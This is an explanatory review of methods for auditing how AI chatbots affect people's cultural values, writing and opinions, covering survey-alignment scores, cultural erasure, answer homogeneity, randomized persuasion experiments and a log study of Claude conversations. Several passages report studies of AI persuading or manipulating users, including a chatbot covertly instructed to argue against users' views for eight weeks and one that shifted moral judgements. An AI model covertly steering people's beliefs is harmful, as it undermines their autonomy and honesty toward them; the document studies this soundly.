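*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains that random error makes a proxy unreliable, while systematic error makes it invalid. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of a respected New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching quality rarely changes that fast, so the score was probably unreliable. According to *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022), researchers with an unreliable measure may be able to keep their theory of the construct and find better proxies, while an invalid measure may still be useful for measuring something else.

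Validity is a matter of degree. Jacobs and Wallach list seven kinds of evidence for it. A good measure looks plausible, covers the whole construct, agrees with trusted measures of the same thing and doesn't track unrelated things. It also predicts related facts and supports well-established hypotheses, and its users have considered the consequences of using it.

A proxy is much easier to check against an independent record, as one of Jacobs and Wallach's cases shows. Some US health systems chose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs, as a proxy for need. Black patients had often had less access to care, so they had cost less than equally ill white patients. In one such model, only 18% of the selected patients were Black. Researchers could find the error because they had separate data on patients' health. Nobody keeps an equivalent record of cultural representation, so auditors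 have to rely more on agreement between proxies, which can mislead. Jacobs and Wallach point out that crime-risk scores based on arrests will tend to agree even if arrests are a poor guide to crime.

### Comparing a model's answers with national surveys

An auditor can assess a model's values directly by giving it a questionnaire that people in many countries have already answered. The Values Survey Module has 24 questions and yields scores on six dimensions devised by the psychologist Geert Hofstede, such as individualism versus collectivism. GlobalOpinionQA combines questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. The auditor rescales the answers to run from 0 to 1, calculates how far the model's answers are from each country's, and considers the model most "aligned" with the country whose answers are closest.

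*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested how stable these scores are in five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 180 questions with answers from 15 countries. Some runs reversed the order of the answer options, and others had the model reply with a number instead of words. Neither change affects what the question means, yet the average answer often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. One step on these four-point scales is 0.33, so a model can shift that far by moving one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions. Reversing the options could easily change which country an auditor identifies as nearest to the model.

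Khan and colleagues also had models judge pairs of job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before their ratings changed the results greatly for long-term versus short-term orientation but hardly at all for power distance (acceptance of hierarchy). Findings on some dimensions may therefore be more robust than findings on others.

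Khan and colleagues tested a claim by Mazeika and others that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Mazeika's team had made the model choose between two options. Khan's team repeated the comparison for 11 countries and also found unequal preferences when the model had to favour one side. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in 100% of comparisons. The *Singapore Consensus* cites their work as evidence that simple design choices can produce very different results.

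Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking of lives came largely from the format of the question. That seems right as a warning against claims of deeply ingrained biases, but it doesn't make the neutral option the correct format. The format should match the decisions the system will make. If the housing model has to give the last flat to one of two families, it can't choose "no preference", so a forced choice is closer to its job.

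People's survey answers also change with wording and order, and Khan and colleagues based several of their changes on known human effects. But they compared the models' shifts with differences between countries, not with the shifts people would show on the same altered forms. Their attempt to steer models towards particular countries raises a similar doubt. With one prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. A prompt they optimised on half the questions cut this to 1.94. However, a country's answers combine those of many people, which smooths out individual quirks, so a single Brazilian would probably also match Brazil poorly.

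Some of the problem comes from the surveys themselves. When Khan and colleagues grouped countries using only one or two of Hofstede's six dimensions, the groups matched those based on all six little better than chance, in both the human data and the models' answers. They don't consider evaluations of cultural alignment fundamentally invalid, but they recommend that evaluators register their design in advance and have others try to overturn the result. An auditor could also run every question in several formats and report how much the results vary.

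*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that the models it covered gave similar answers for every country, close to the middle of the scale. A model that answers 50 out of 100 for every country will be off by only 2 points for a country whose true score is 52, but by 35 for one whose true score is 85. It will look well aligned with the first country despite having no information about either. The paper therefore proposes a metric that accounts for both how far a model's answers for a country are from the survey results and how far they are from the model's global average.

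Even a perfectly stable score wouldn't settle what the model ought to match. In *Sima Alunty*, Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) took real profiles from an Indian matchmaking site, varied only caste and income, and had five families of models rate them from the viewpoint of a bride or groom of a stated caste. Average ratings were up to about 30% higher for same-caste matches than for matches between castes. Ratings also fell with distance in the caste hierarchy, with a further penalty for Dalits, the group historically treated as "untouchable". Judged against national survey data, some of this pattern is accurate, since a 2012 Indian survey found that only 5% of marriages were between castes. Naik and colleagues say the same pattern reproduces a hierarchy that excludes people. The ratings can't settle which interpretation an audit should adopt. Jacobs and Wallach argue that such disagreements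 are about values, and that people should debate them openly instead of settling them through a choice of formula.

These scores describe a model, but a harm to values is a change in people, so none of the scores measures the harm itself. Users may be unmoved by a model with eccentric opinions, and a model with average opinions may gradually pull a minority towards the average.

### Counting what a model leaves out

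*Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani et al., 2025) distinguishes omission, where a culture doesn't appear at all, from simplification, where only one aspect of it appears. The study tested Google's PaLM and PaLM 2, which are several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the method is still worth examining.

To measure simplification, the researchers had PaLM write 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities, and three of the eleven raters marked the themes in each one. Eight of the ten cities that scored highest on culture were Western, while nine of the ten lowest were in Africa or Asia. About 21% of the descriptions of African cities had a cultural theme, but one of the five prompts asked directly about the city's culture, so that prompt alone could have produced a rate of about 20%. Descriptions of African cities were more likely to have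 an economic theme than those of cities on any other continent. All the raters came from India, and the researchers acknowledge that raters may lack the knowledge to judge such varied places.

The test for omission used 280 answers to questions such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?" Eight of 22 world regions never appeared, including the Caribbean and Western, Eastern and Central Africa. London was the only Northern European city mentioned. If the answers were independent, a region with no mentions in 280 answers could still have a true mention rate of up to about 1%. The published rates add up to about 2.4 regions per answer, so the average answer left out around 20. A region's absence from a single answer therefore means little, and the evidence comes from the pattern across answers.

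It's less clear what to compare the pattern with, and the amount of erasure measured in the same 280 answers depends on that choice. Western Africa is badly under-represented if regions should appear in proportion to population, but the shortfall is probably much smaller if they should appear in proportion to current tourism. Giving every region an equal share would mean recommending Micronesia as often as Western Europe.

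Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, offer a way to make this choice explicit. In their definition, someone who alleges erasure has to specify six things:

- the target, such as West African cities
- the object of analysis, here the 280 travel answers
- the background conditions, meaning the unjust pattern that the outputs would continue, such as a habit in Western media of treating Africa as a place without art
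- the base knowledge that the outputs should reflect, perhaps the world's art scenes
- an alternative that would continue the pattern less, for example answers that send some art lovers to Dakar or Lagos
- the de-emphasis, which is how the actual outputs play down the target compared with the alternative

A count of zero helps only with the last of these, and without the rest anyone can interpret it as they like. The definition also rules out some weak accusations. For example, a summary normally can't erase people's nationalities if the original document never mentioned them.

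Rewriting is easier to audit because the writer's own text provides a comparison. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) measures how many cultural markers disappear when language models rewrite texts from different varieties of English. Across 22,350 outputs, the average loss was 10.26%. Honorifics, politeness conventions and similar features disappeared 1.9 times as often as individual words, and the worst model erased 5.9 times as much as the best. The overall meaning often survived, so an auditor who checked only for accuracy would often have missed the loss. Telling the model to preserve the markers cut erasure by 29%. But a writer may want some markers removed, for instance in a formal letter, and the erasure rate doesn't distinguish these losses from unwanted ones.

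Other critics doubt that any score of this kind is adequate. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) object that benchmark scores presuppose a single correct representation, when a representation's meaning depends on who sees it and in what context.

### Measuring how alike the answers are

Researchers who worry about cultural flattening also measure the variety of a model's output. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and selected 100, such as a request for a motto for a social media page. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each of the 100 from every model and converted each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they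 point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.

In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how high two different ideas would score for similarity. Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but they call this only a reference for the scale, because those answers mostly respond to different requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter comparison, pairing answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs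 was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The comparable figure from Jiang and colleagues, under a sampling method meant to increase variety, was 61.2%. Highly similar answers were therefore about two to three times as common as in the stricter comparison, a much smaller excess than a comparison with unrelated text suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the best-known example, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time and the answers seemed to form two groups, rivers and weavers. They collected 750 new metaphors from 15 models and, instead of using embeddings, had another language model label what each one compared time to, allowing several labels per answer. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers. Weavers appeared in only 13.6%, less often than sculptors and pickpockets, and many rarer images also appeared. The answers were concentrated, but they did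 not form two groups. Time also produced some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics they tried, so it is a poor example of how models usually behave.

The result also depends on the prompt. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for originality in various ways, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest prompts. The number of distinct ideas didn't change significantly. An auditor who tests a model with bare prompts may therefore measure a different degree of sameness than users see in a product that adds its own instructions.

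No similarity measure has yet passed a proper validity check for this purpose. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend collecting people's judgements of how similar the answers are, then testing which automatic measure best matches those judgements. Using a language model as the judge would be circular, because such models tend to score text higher when it resembles their own.

### What a fall in diversity establishes

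Sorting answers into themes gives a simpler measure. Suppose an auditor asks a model for 100 descriptions of a wedding, and coders sort them by main theme: the religious rite, the feast, the music, or the dealings between the two families. If $p_i$ is the share of answers with theme $i$, Simpson's diversity index is

$$D=1-\sum_i p_i^2.$$

This is the probability that two answers drawn at random, with replacement, have different themes. If the four themes are equally common, $D = 1-4\times0.25^2 = 0.75$. After an update, 70% of the answers describe the rite and 10% each of the others, so

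$$D=1-(0.70^2+3\times0.10^2)=0.48.$$

A change this large in 100 answers is very unlikely to be chance, so the new version's answers to this prompt are more concentrated, as measured by this list of themes. The score depends on the list. If the coders had treated feast and music as one theme, the even split would have scored 0.625 from the start.

The index also doesn't show whether any theme has disappeared. A 60/40 split between two themes gives $1-(0.36+0.16)$, which is 0.48 again, even though the other two themes are gone. These results are very different for an auditor concerned with erasure, so the report should give the largest share and name any missing themes next to the index. Rao's quadratic entropy, one of the measures Schaeffer and colleagues use, improves on Simpson's index by giving more weight to pairs of answers that differ more. But it requires measuring how different two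 themes are, which often means using embeddings again.

The fall to 0.48 doesn't show harm. If 80% of people in the region would describe the rite, 10% the feast and 5% each of the others, their own diversity would be about 0.35, and the updated model's answers would still be more varied than theirs. The index would also be the same whether the dominant 70% of answers described a minority's neglected ceremony or the white dress and tiered cake already common in advertisements. A narrow range of answers is sometimes desirable, as when people ask what to do about a gas leak.

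To judge whether a model is too uniform, an auditor needs people's answers to the same prompts. People might well choose a river as a metaphor for time as often as models do, for example, since it is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. But human answers are becoming hard to get. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out how people answer three prompts, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they didn't use them as a baseline. Auditors may have to collect answers under supervision or rely on writing from before chatbots. If the model then turned out to be narrower than people, that would be what safety engineers call a hazard. To find out whether the model's answers lead people to write or think more narrowly, the auditor would have to study the people who read them.

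## Experiments on writing, opinions and trust in decisions

People can't tell how a chatbot has changed them, because they can't know what they would think now if they had never used it. Researchers can estimate such effects by randomly assigning some people to write with AI and others to write alone, so that the groups differ at first only by chance. The people who wrote alone then show roughly how the others would have written without AI (the *counterfactual*). Comparing existing users with non-users is less reliable, because the two groups probably differed from the start.

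Let $Y_i(1)$ be person $i$'s opinion after using the AI and $Y_i(0)$ the opinion the same person would have held without it. Nobody can observe both, but the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the average effect,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\right].$$

An experiment can establish an effect even if no participant notices it. However, the average effect may be zero if a chatbot pulls everyone's opinions towards the middle, because the people who move up cancel out the people who move down. An auditor looking for this flattening should therefore also compare how widely opinions vary within each group.

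### Writing with suggestions from another culture

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States for *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: three about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned participants to write either alone or with autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o.

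Indian and American texts on the same topic had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. The researchers compared AI-assisted texts from each country with unassisted texts from the other to find the direction of the change. AI moved Indian writers 0.22 standard deviations closer to the Americans' unassisted style, and Americans 0.12 closer to the Indians'. The claim that writing converged on Western styles rests partly on the difference between those two figures, which the researchers didn't test for statistical significance.

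They also overstated their statistical certainty by treating every pair of essays as independent. The 2,784 similarity scores for unassisted writing came from only 53 people, so each essay appears in many pairs. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) describes in its title a flaw in this kind of similarity score, but length is a smaller concern here because the essays in all four groups were about equally long.

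In a second test, the researchers trained a classifier to identify whether a writer was from India or the US using the leave request alone, without relying on pairs. Its accuracy fell from 82.9% for emails written without AI to 60% for those written with it, close to the roughly 55% it would have scored by always guessing the larger group.

Some of this convergence was almost inevitable, because the same AI had supplied about 53% of the characters in the Indian texts and 42% in the American ones. The details that disappeared are more informative. Indians who wrote alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi, while those who wrote with AI tended to describe sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The evidence that people's choices changed is weaker. Among the Indians, 54% of those who wrote alone and 44% of those who wrote with AI chose Indian public figures, a gap that chance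 could easily produce in groups of 24 and 36.

A newer experiment used whole drafts instead of short suggestions. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write three emails to a boss in their own language. Participants wrote the first email unaided. For the other two, they could edit an AI draft, which was direct in one case and full of apologies and polite hedges in the other. The researchers counted such markers of indirectness per 100 words. The direct draft lowered the Japanese writers' score by 3.70, while the polite one raised it by only 0.23. For Americans, the polite draft raised the score by 4.90 and the direct one lowered it by 0.53. AI drafts can therefore shift writing away from Western styles as well as towards them.

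Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts are most disruptive when they clash with the writer's culture. Simple arithmetic may explain most of this. If a share $r$ of the final email comes from a draft with a score of $d$, and a writer with a usual score of $b$ writes the rest as usual, the score changes by about

$$r\,d+(1-r)\,b-b=r\,(d-b).$$

On average, more than 85% of the words in the final emails came from the draft, so the emails moved most of the way to the draft's style. The people whose own style was furthest from the draft's therefore moved most, and a special effect of cultural mismatch isn't needed to explain this.

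An auditor could conclude from these experiments that an assistant of this kind changes the texts people send, but not how often it does so in practice. Sakai and colleagues chose the drafts with the greatest contrast, and models prompted in Japanese produced more indirect drafts than models prompted in English, so Japanese users may rarely see the blunt version. The analysis also left out anyone who didn't generate both drafts, which removed about a third of the Americans but hardly any of the Japanese. The form of the tool also matters. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) gave people one job in an otherwise automated chain of planning, writing, reviewing and revising, and found that the trade-off between creativity and diversity depended on which job they had.

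Both cultural experiments lasted a single session, and neither tested how people wrote afterward without the AI. A better audit would collect unassisted writing before and after several weeks of use. If the AI users' later texts were closer to the model's style than a control group's, the writers themselves would have changed. The audit might also assign AI to whole offices instead of individuals, because people who receive AI-written emails may adjust their own style. If those people were in the control group, the comparison would understate the effect.

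The auditor would still need evidence of harm, since some writers may be glad to apologise less. Japanese managers could read the emails without knowing which were AI-assisted and say whether any seemed disrespectful.

### How far opinions move, and for how long

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues had people write about social media with a model that favoured one side. Afterwards, 45% of those whose model supported social media said it was good for society, while opinion in the control group was balanced.

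Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two later experiments by Williams-Ceci and others, with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, suggestions favouring standardised tests moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. A plain list of the same arguments had less effect. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words, but this comparison is weaker than the main one because that group was self-selected. The second experiment measured opinions weeks beforehand and covered topics such as the death penalty and fracking. Telling people about the bias, whether before or after the task, didn't reduce the shift. A warning may still change how people use a tool. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied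 on the AI less when they knew its values.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. They then discussed four of the acts with a persuasive chatbot and four with a neutral one. When the persuasive chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 on a nine-point scale, and was 6.81 about two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, but only 26 people were in that comparison. Judgements about punishment changed little and inconsistently.

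The chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was above five and for strictness when it was below. This is a weakness in the design, because extreme ratings tend to drift back towards the average when people repeat them, even without a chatbot. Teng and colleagues report that their checks ruled out this explanation, but choosing the direction at random would have been cleaner. They also describe the effect as strengthening over two weeks, although the ratings after the conversation and at follow-up didn't differ significantly.

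Longer follow-ups show opinions moving most of the way back to where they started. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the initial effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted 2,782 people again five to ten months after a conversation about British policy. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders, some of them champion debaters, had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero.

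All these experiments guaranteed a persuasive exchange. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion that had to arise naturally in conversation. They built a general-purpose chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered an opening. The other two groups used the unmodified chatbot, and one of these had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

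Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation by 0.36. Covert arguments rarely reached anyone. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users in that group never encountered the topic. Assignment to the covert group increased the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points, so the estimated effect on those it actually reached is

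$$\frac{0.034}{0.51}\approx 0.07$$

standard deviations, still far below 0.36. Part of the remaining gap may be due to timing, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among people with an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, the covert group's shift was 0.099. That comparison is only suggestive, since people's own behaviour determined who was in it.

This is the best evidence so far against expecting large covert effects from a changed instruction, but it can't rule out small ones. On a yes-or-no version of the policy, the estimated shift was one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. By the earlier calculation, reliably detecting a one-point shift takes about 39,000 people per group, and this comparison had 2,566 in total. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that effects of this size could matter in a close election.

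The experiment also had no group without a chatbot. Any effect the ordinary version had on all its users, such as flattering them or making them less patient with friends, would cancel out of the comparison. To find such effects, an auditor would have to persuade some regular users to stop using chatbots for weeks.

How long a study runs can also change the apparent direction of an effect. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that AI designed to seek a relationship initially made people feel better than AI designed to avoid one. The advantage shrank over repeated sessions, and people's wider psychological and social health didn't improve. An audit of one session would have recorded only the initial benefit. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed 992 people through five days of seeking advice and found that personalised models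 changed how they sought advice and shared information. Five days is long enough to see habits start to change, but probably too short to learn whether people came to regret it.

### Influence and harm

Suppose two people believe that cycle lanes have made their city's roads deadlier. A chatbot shows the first person the accident records, explains how to read them and answers objections, and the person's opinion moves two points on a five-point scale. Another chatbot invents a study, and the second person's opinion moves by the same amount. The experiment records the same effect for both, even though the first person has learned something and only the second has been wronged.

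The size of a shift in opinion doesn't measure its harm. Across nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. If larger shifts were more harmful, talking people out of conspiracy theories would be worse than the 0.36 shift on basic income that Velez and colleagues report.

Researchers try to separate *rational persuasion*, which works through evidence and honest argument, from *manipulation*, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they disagree about where the boundary lies. Two proposed tests are whether the influence was hidden and whether it bypassed reason. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) finds problems with both. For example, peer pressure and charm can manipulate people without bypassing reason. People also often believe what others tell them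 without conscious reasoning, and nobody would call that manipulation.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports nine experiments by Google DeepMind with 10,101 people. It counts manipulative cues in the model's messages as a proxy for *process harm*, meaning that the method of influence is itself wrong, and uses changes in belief or behaviour as a proxy for *outcome harm*. Measuring them separately lets an auditor report a manipulative attempt that failed. But the second proxy can't distinguish a bad change from a good one, so the auditor also has to check what people came to believe and why.

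Auditors can start by checking whether the model's claims are true. Asking participants whether they found the arguments convincing can't replace this check. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the number of factual claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (correlation 0.05).

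For a harm to values, the auditor also needs to know whether people would reject how the change came about. After the experiment, the auditor could tell participants exactly what the chatbot had been instructed to do, show them the best opposing arguments, and then ask whether they stood by their new view and whether they objected to the method. The answers may be ambiguous. Williams-Ceci's participants kept their shifted opinions when they learned of the bias. They may have found the arguments good, or they may have been unable to undo the influence. Giving people more time and a balanced discussion could help distinguish the two explanations.

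People may also change their attitudes without changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type and found no correlation between their effects on attitudes and on behaviour. Providing information about an issue was among the most effective ways to change people's attitudes but the least effective way to get them to sign a petition. An auditor concerned with behaviour should therefore measure it directly. Evidence of a changed attitude may not be enough in law either. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that manipulation becomes a legal wrong only once someone proves an additional harm.

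### Accepting a decision

Experiments on perceived legitimacy usually use *vignettes*, short written scenarios in which researchers vary who decides or what reasons the decider gives. Participants then rate how fair the decision seems or say whether they would accept it, and researchers use these answers as a proxy for perceived legitimacy.

In the first four studies in *For Me or Against Me?*, people thought a decision that went against them was fairer, and were more willing to accept it, if an AI had made it than if a human had. A fifth study, with 1,092 people, tested whether information about AI bias would change these reactions. If the pattern holds outside vignettes, the housing office could make its refusals more acceptable by attributing them to the model, without improving any of its decisions.

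Evidence on how giving reasons affects people's views of a decision is mixed. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes an experiment in which clear, individual reasons made decisions seem fairer and narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between human and automated deciders. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on explanation styles, in which style mattered mainly when participants could compare several. Applicants normally get only one decision letter, so an auditor who shows testers four versions side by side may find differences that no applicant would notice.

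*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that explanations made AI systems seem much more explainable but hardly any fairer. Perceived fairness rose by 0.60 points on the rating scale in one comparison, with a confidence interval that just included zero, and by 0.19 points in another. When the stated reason was discriminatory, fairness ratings were 2.50 and 1.85 points lower than with an ordinary explanation. Disclosing a discriminatory reason therefore lowered ratings by about 1.9 and 1.7 points compared with giving no reason. Participants reacted sensibly, but their ratings imply that an institution that discriminates would be rated fairer if it gave no reason for its decisions.

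Vignette readers also have nothing at stake. The housing office could run a field experiment by randomly varying its real refusal letters. Some would give individual reasons and others the legal minimum, and some would put the right to appeal in the first paragraph instead of on the back page. To compare human and automated decisions honestly, the office would have to vary how decisions were actually made, not just the name on the letter. It would then survey applicants and count appeals.

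Fewer appeals could mean that applicants understood a correct decision or that they trusted a wrong one. The auditor can find out which by having an independent reviewer decide the cases again, including those nobody appealed. Suppose the office sends 1,000 plain letters and 1,000 reassuring ones, and the reviewer finds 100 wrong refusals in each group. If 40 of the wrongly refused applicants appeal after a plain letter but only 20 after a reassuring one, 20 more people in the reassuring group are left without a remedy, even if the reassuring letter scores higher in the survey.

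## Records of how people use deployed systems

To find out how often chatbots affect people outside experiments, auditors study records of ordinary use: conversation logs, text and speech from before and after chatbots arrived, and databases of reported incidents. These records cover far more people than an experiment can, but they have no control group.

### A week of conversations with Claude

In the first large study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched the logs of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs of what they call disempowerment. By their definition, people are disempowered to the extent that they hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their values. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

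A transcript rarely shows what someone's real values are, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for three kinds of distortion. Reality distortion potential arises when, for example, Claude confirms a user's suspicion that a neighbour is spying on them. Value judgement distortion potential arises when users ask Claude to make moral judgements for them, such as whether a partner is a bad person. Action distortion potential arises when users let Claude make decisions that depend on their values, or send a break-up message exactly as Claude wrote it.

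The researchers randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from consumer traffic between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations that were barely relevant, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims, leaving 110,233, or about 7%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded these for each distortion on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. It also graded four factors that might make distortion more likely, including emotional attachment to Claude and the user's vulnerability. Models then summarised and grouped the flagged conversations so that the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's chats.

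In the examples from the instructions for grading value judgements, the grade is mild if a user asks once whether it was wrong to stop replying to someone after three dates and Claude gives a firm verdict. The grade is moderate if a user asks over eight messages whether they were selfish in a family conflict about a wedding, and severe if a user asks more than 40 times whether they are a good person. If Claude responds to such questions by asking what matters to the user, the grade is none.

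This scale measures how far people delegate moral judgement, as a proxy for harm to values. Its instructions exclude conversations in which Claude mainly agrees with a judgement the user has already expressed, which leaves a large gap. The chatbot discussed earlier, which sides with its user in every quarrel until the user forgives less readily, could receive a grade of "none" unless it added its own moral verdicts about the other people.

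Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about 1 in 1,300. The paper shows the other two severe rates only in a chart, but *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, an online summary of the study, gives them as roughly 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 2,100 would mean about 48,000 conversations with severe value judgement distortion potential.

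The rates vary widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of use. A chatbot's overall rate could therefore fall just because more programmers used it, so an auditor should report the rates by topic.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for actual distortion, using signs such as a user's regret about a message they had sent. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, distorted actions in 0.018%, and no distorted value judgements. The last result is weak evidence that value judgements weren't distorted, because it is unclear whether the detector would recognise a case. They had refined the other two detectors on a handful of real examples, but couldn't find one to test this detector on. A person whose values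 have shifted may also never notice, or may realise it a year later and not go back to tell the chatbot.

### False alarms and human review

To check Opus's grading, one person graded 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 grades. Opus chose the same grade 74% of the time and came within one grade 96% of the time. The second figure is generous because it includes cases where the person chose "moderate" and Opus chose "mild", and many of the study's results concern the share of conversations graded moderate or severe. The researchers also deliberately included many severe cases, which helps to show whether Opus recognises them but not how often it raises false alarms in ordinary conversations.

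False alarms matter most when the harm is rare. A classifier's *sensitivity* is the share of true cases it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless conversations it leaves unflagged. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a true case, and a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Among a million conversations there are 1,000 true cases, of which it flags 900. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, or 9,990. The share of flags that are correct is

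$$\frac{900}{900+9{,}990}\approx 8\%.$$

An auditor who simply reported the share of flagged conversations would put the harm at 1.09%, about eleven times its true rate. With known error rates, the auditor can correct this:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{flagged share}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}=\frac{0.01089+0.99-1}{0.90+0.99-1}=0.001.$$

But a small error in the assumed specificity changes the corrected estimate a lot. If the auditor wrongly believes that the specificity is 99.1%, the estimate more than doubles, to 0.21%, and if they believe it is 98.9%, the estimate falls below zero. To measure specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to label about 38,000 harmless conversations.

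The classifier in the Claude study gave a severe grade for value judgements to only about 1 conversation in 2,100. Its false alarms can't have been more common than that, so its specificity for severe cases must have been much higher than 99%. False alarms could still account for many of the flags. If Opus gave a severe grade to one harmless conversation in 4,200, about half the severe cases would be false, and a test on 50 conversations can't rule this out. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

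Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms. In the worked example, they would have to read 10,890 flagged conversations, which at ten minutes each is about a year's work for one person. Reading even just the summaries can reveal mistakes that a score doesn't show. For example, among the conversations Opus had flagged because users treated Claude as an authority, the second most common pattern was the reverse: users made Claude call them "Master".

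Reviewing the flags doesn't recover the 100 true cases that the classifier missed. These are scattered among 989,110 unflagged conversations, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 10,000 at random to expect to find one. The researchers checked their first filter on 5,000 conversations and found that it had discarded about 12% of those that Opus would have graded moderate or severe on at least one scale. This check can't reveal cases that Opus would also have missed.

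Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as harm. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), Jiao, Chen and colleagues had two people independently classify reports of AI incidents involving children. Their agreement on the category of harm was 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 for firm conclusions. Agreement was lowest where the boundaries between categories are open to dispute. A larger team would produce a steadier average, but it wouldn't settle when asking for moral advice becomes dependence. Even a careful reader can't tell from a single chat whether the user ignored the advice.

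Privacy also restricts review, so nobody read the raw conversations in the December sample. The human grader instead worked on conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which are a different group and may contain more problems. The study's accuracy figures therefore come from the rated conversations, while its rates come from the December sample.

### Approval at the time and regret later

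Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 rated conversations. The share with moderate or severe distortion potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out. Sensitive topics became more common over the year, but rates also rose within those topics, so the change in topics can't fully explain the rise.

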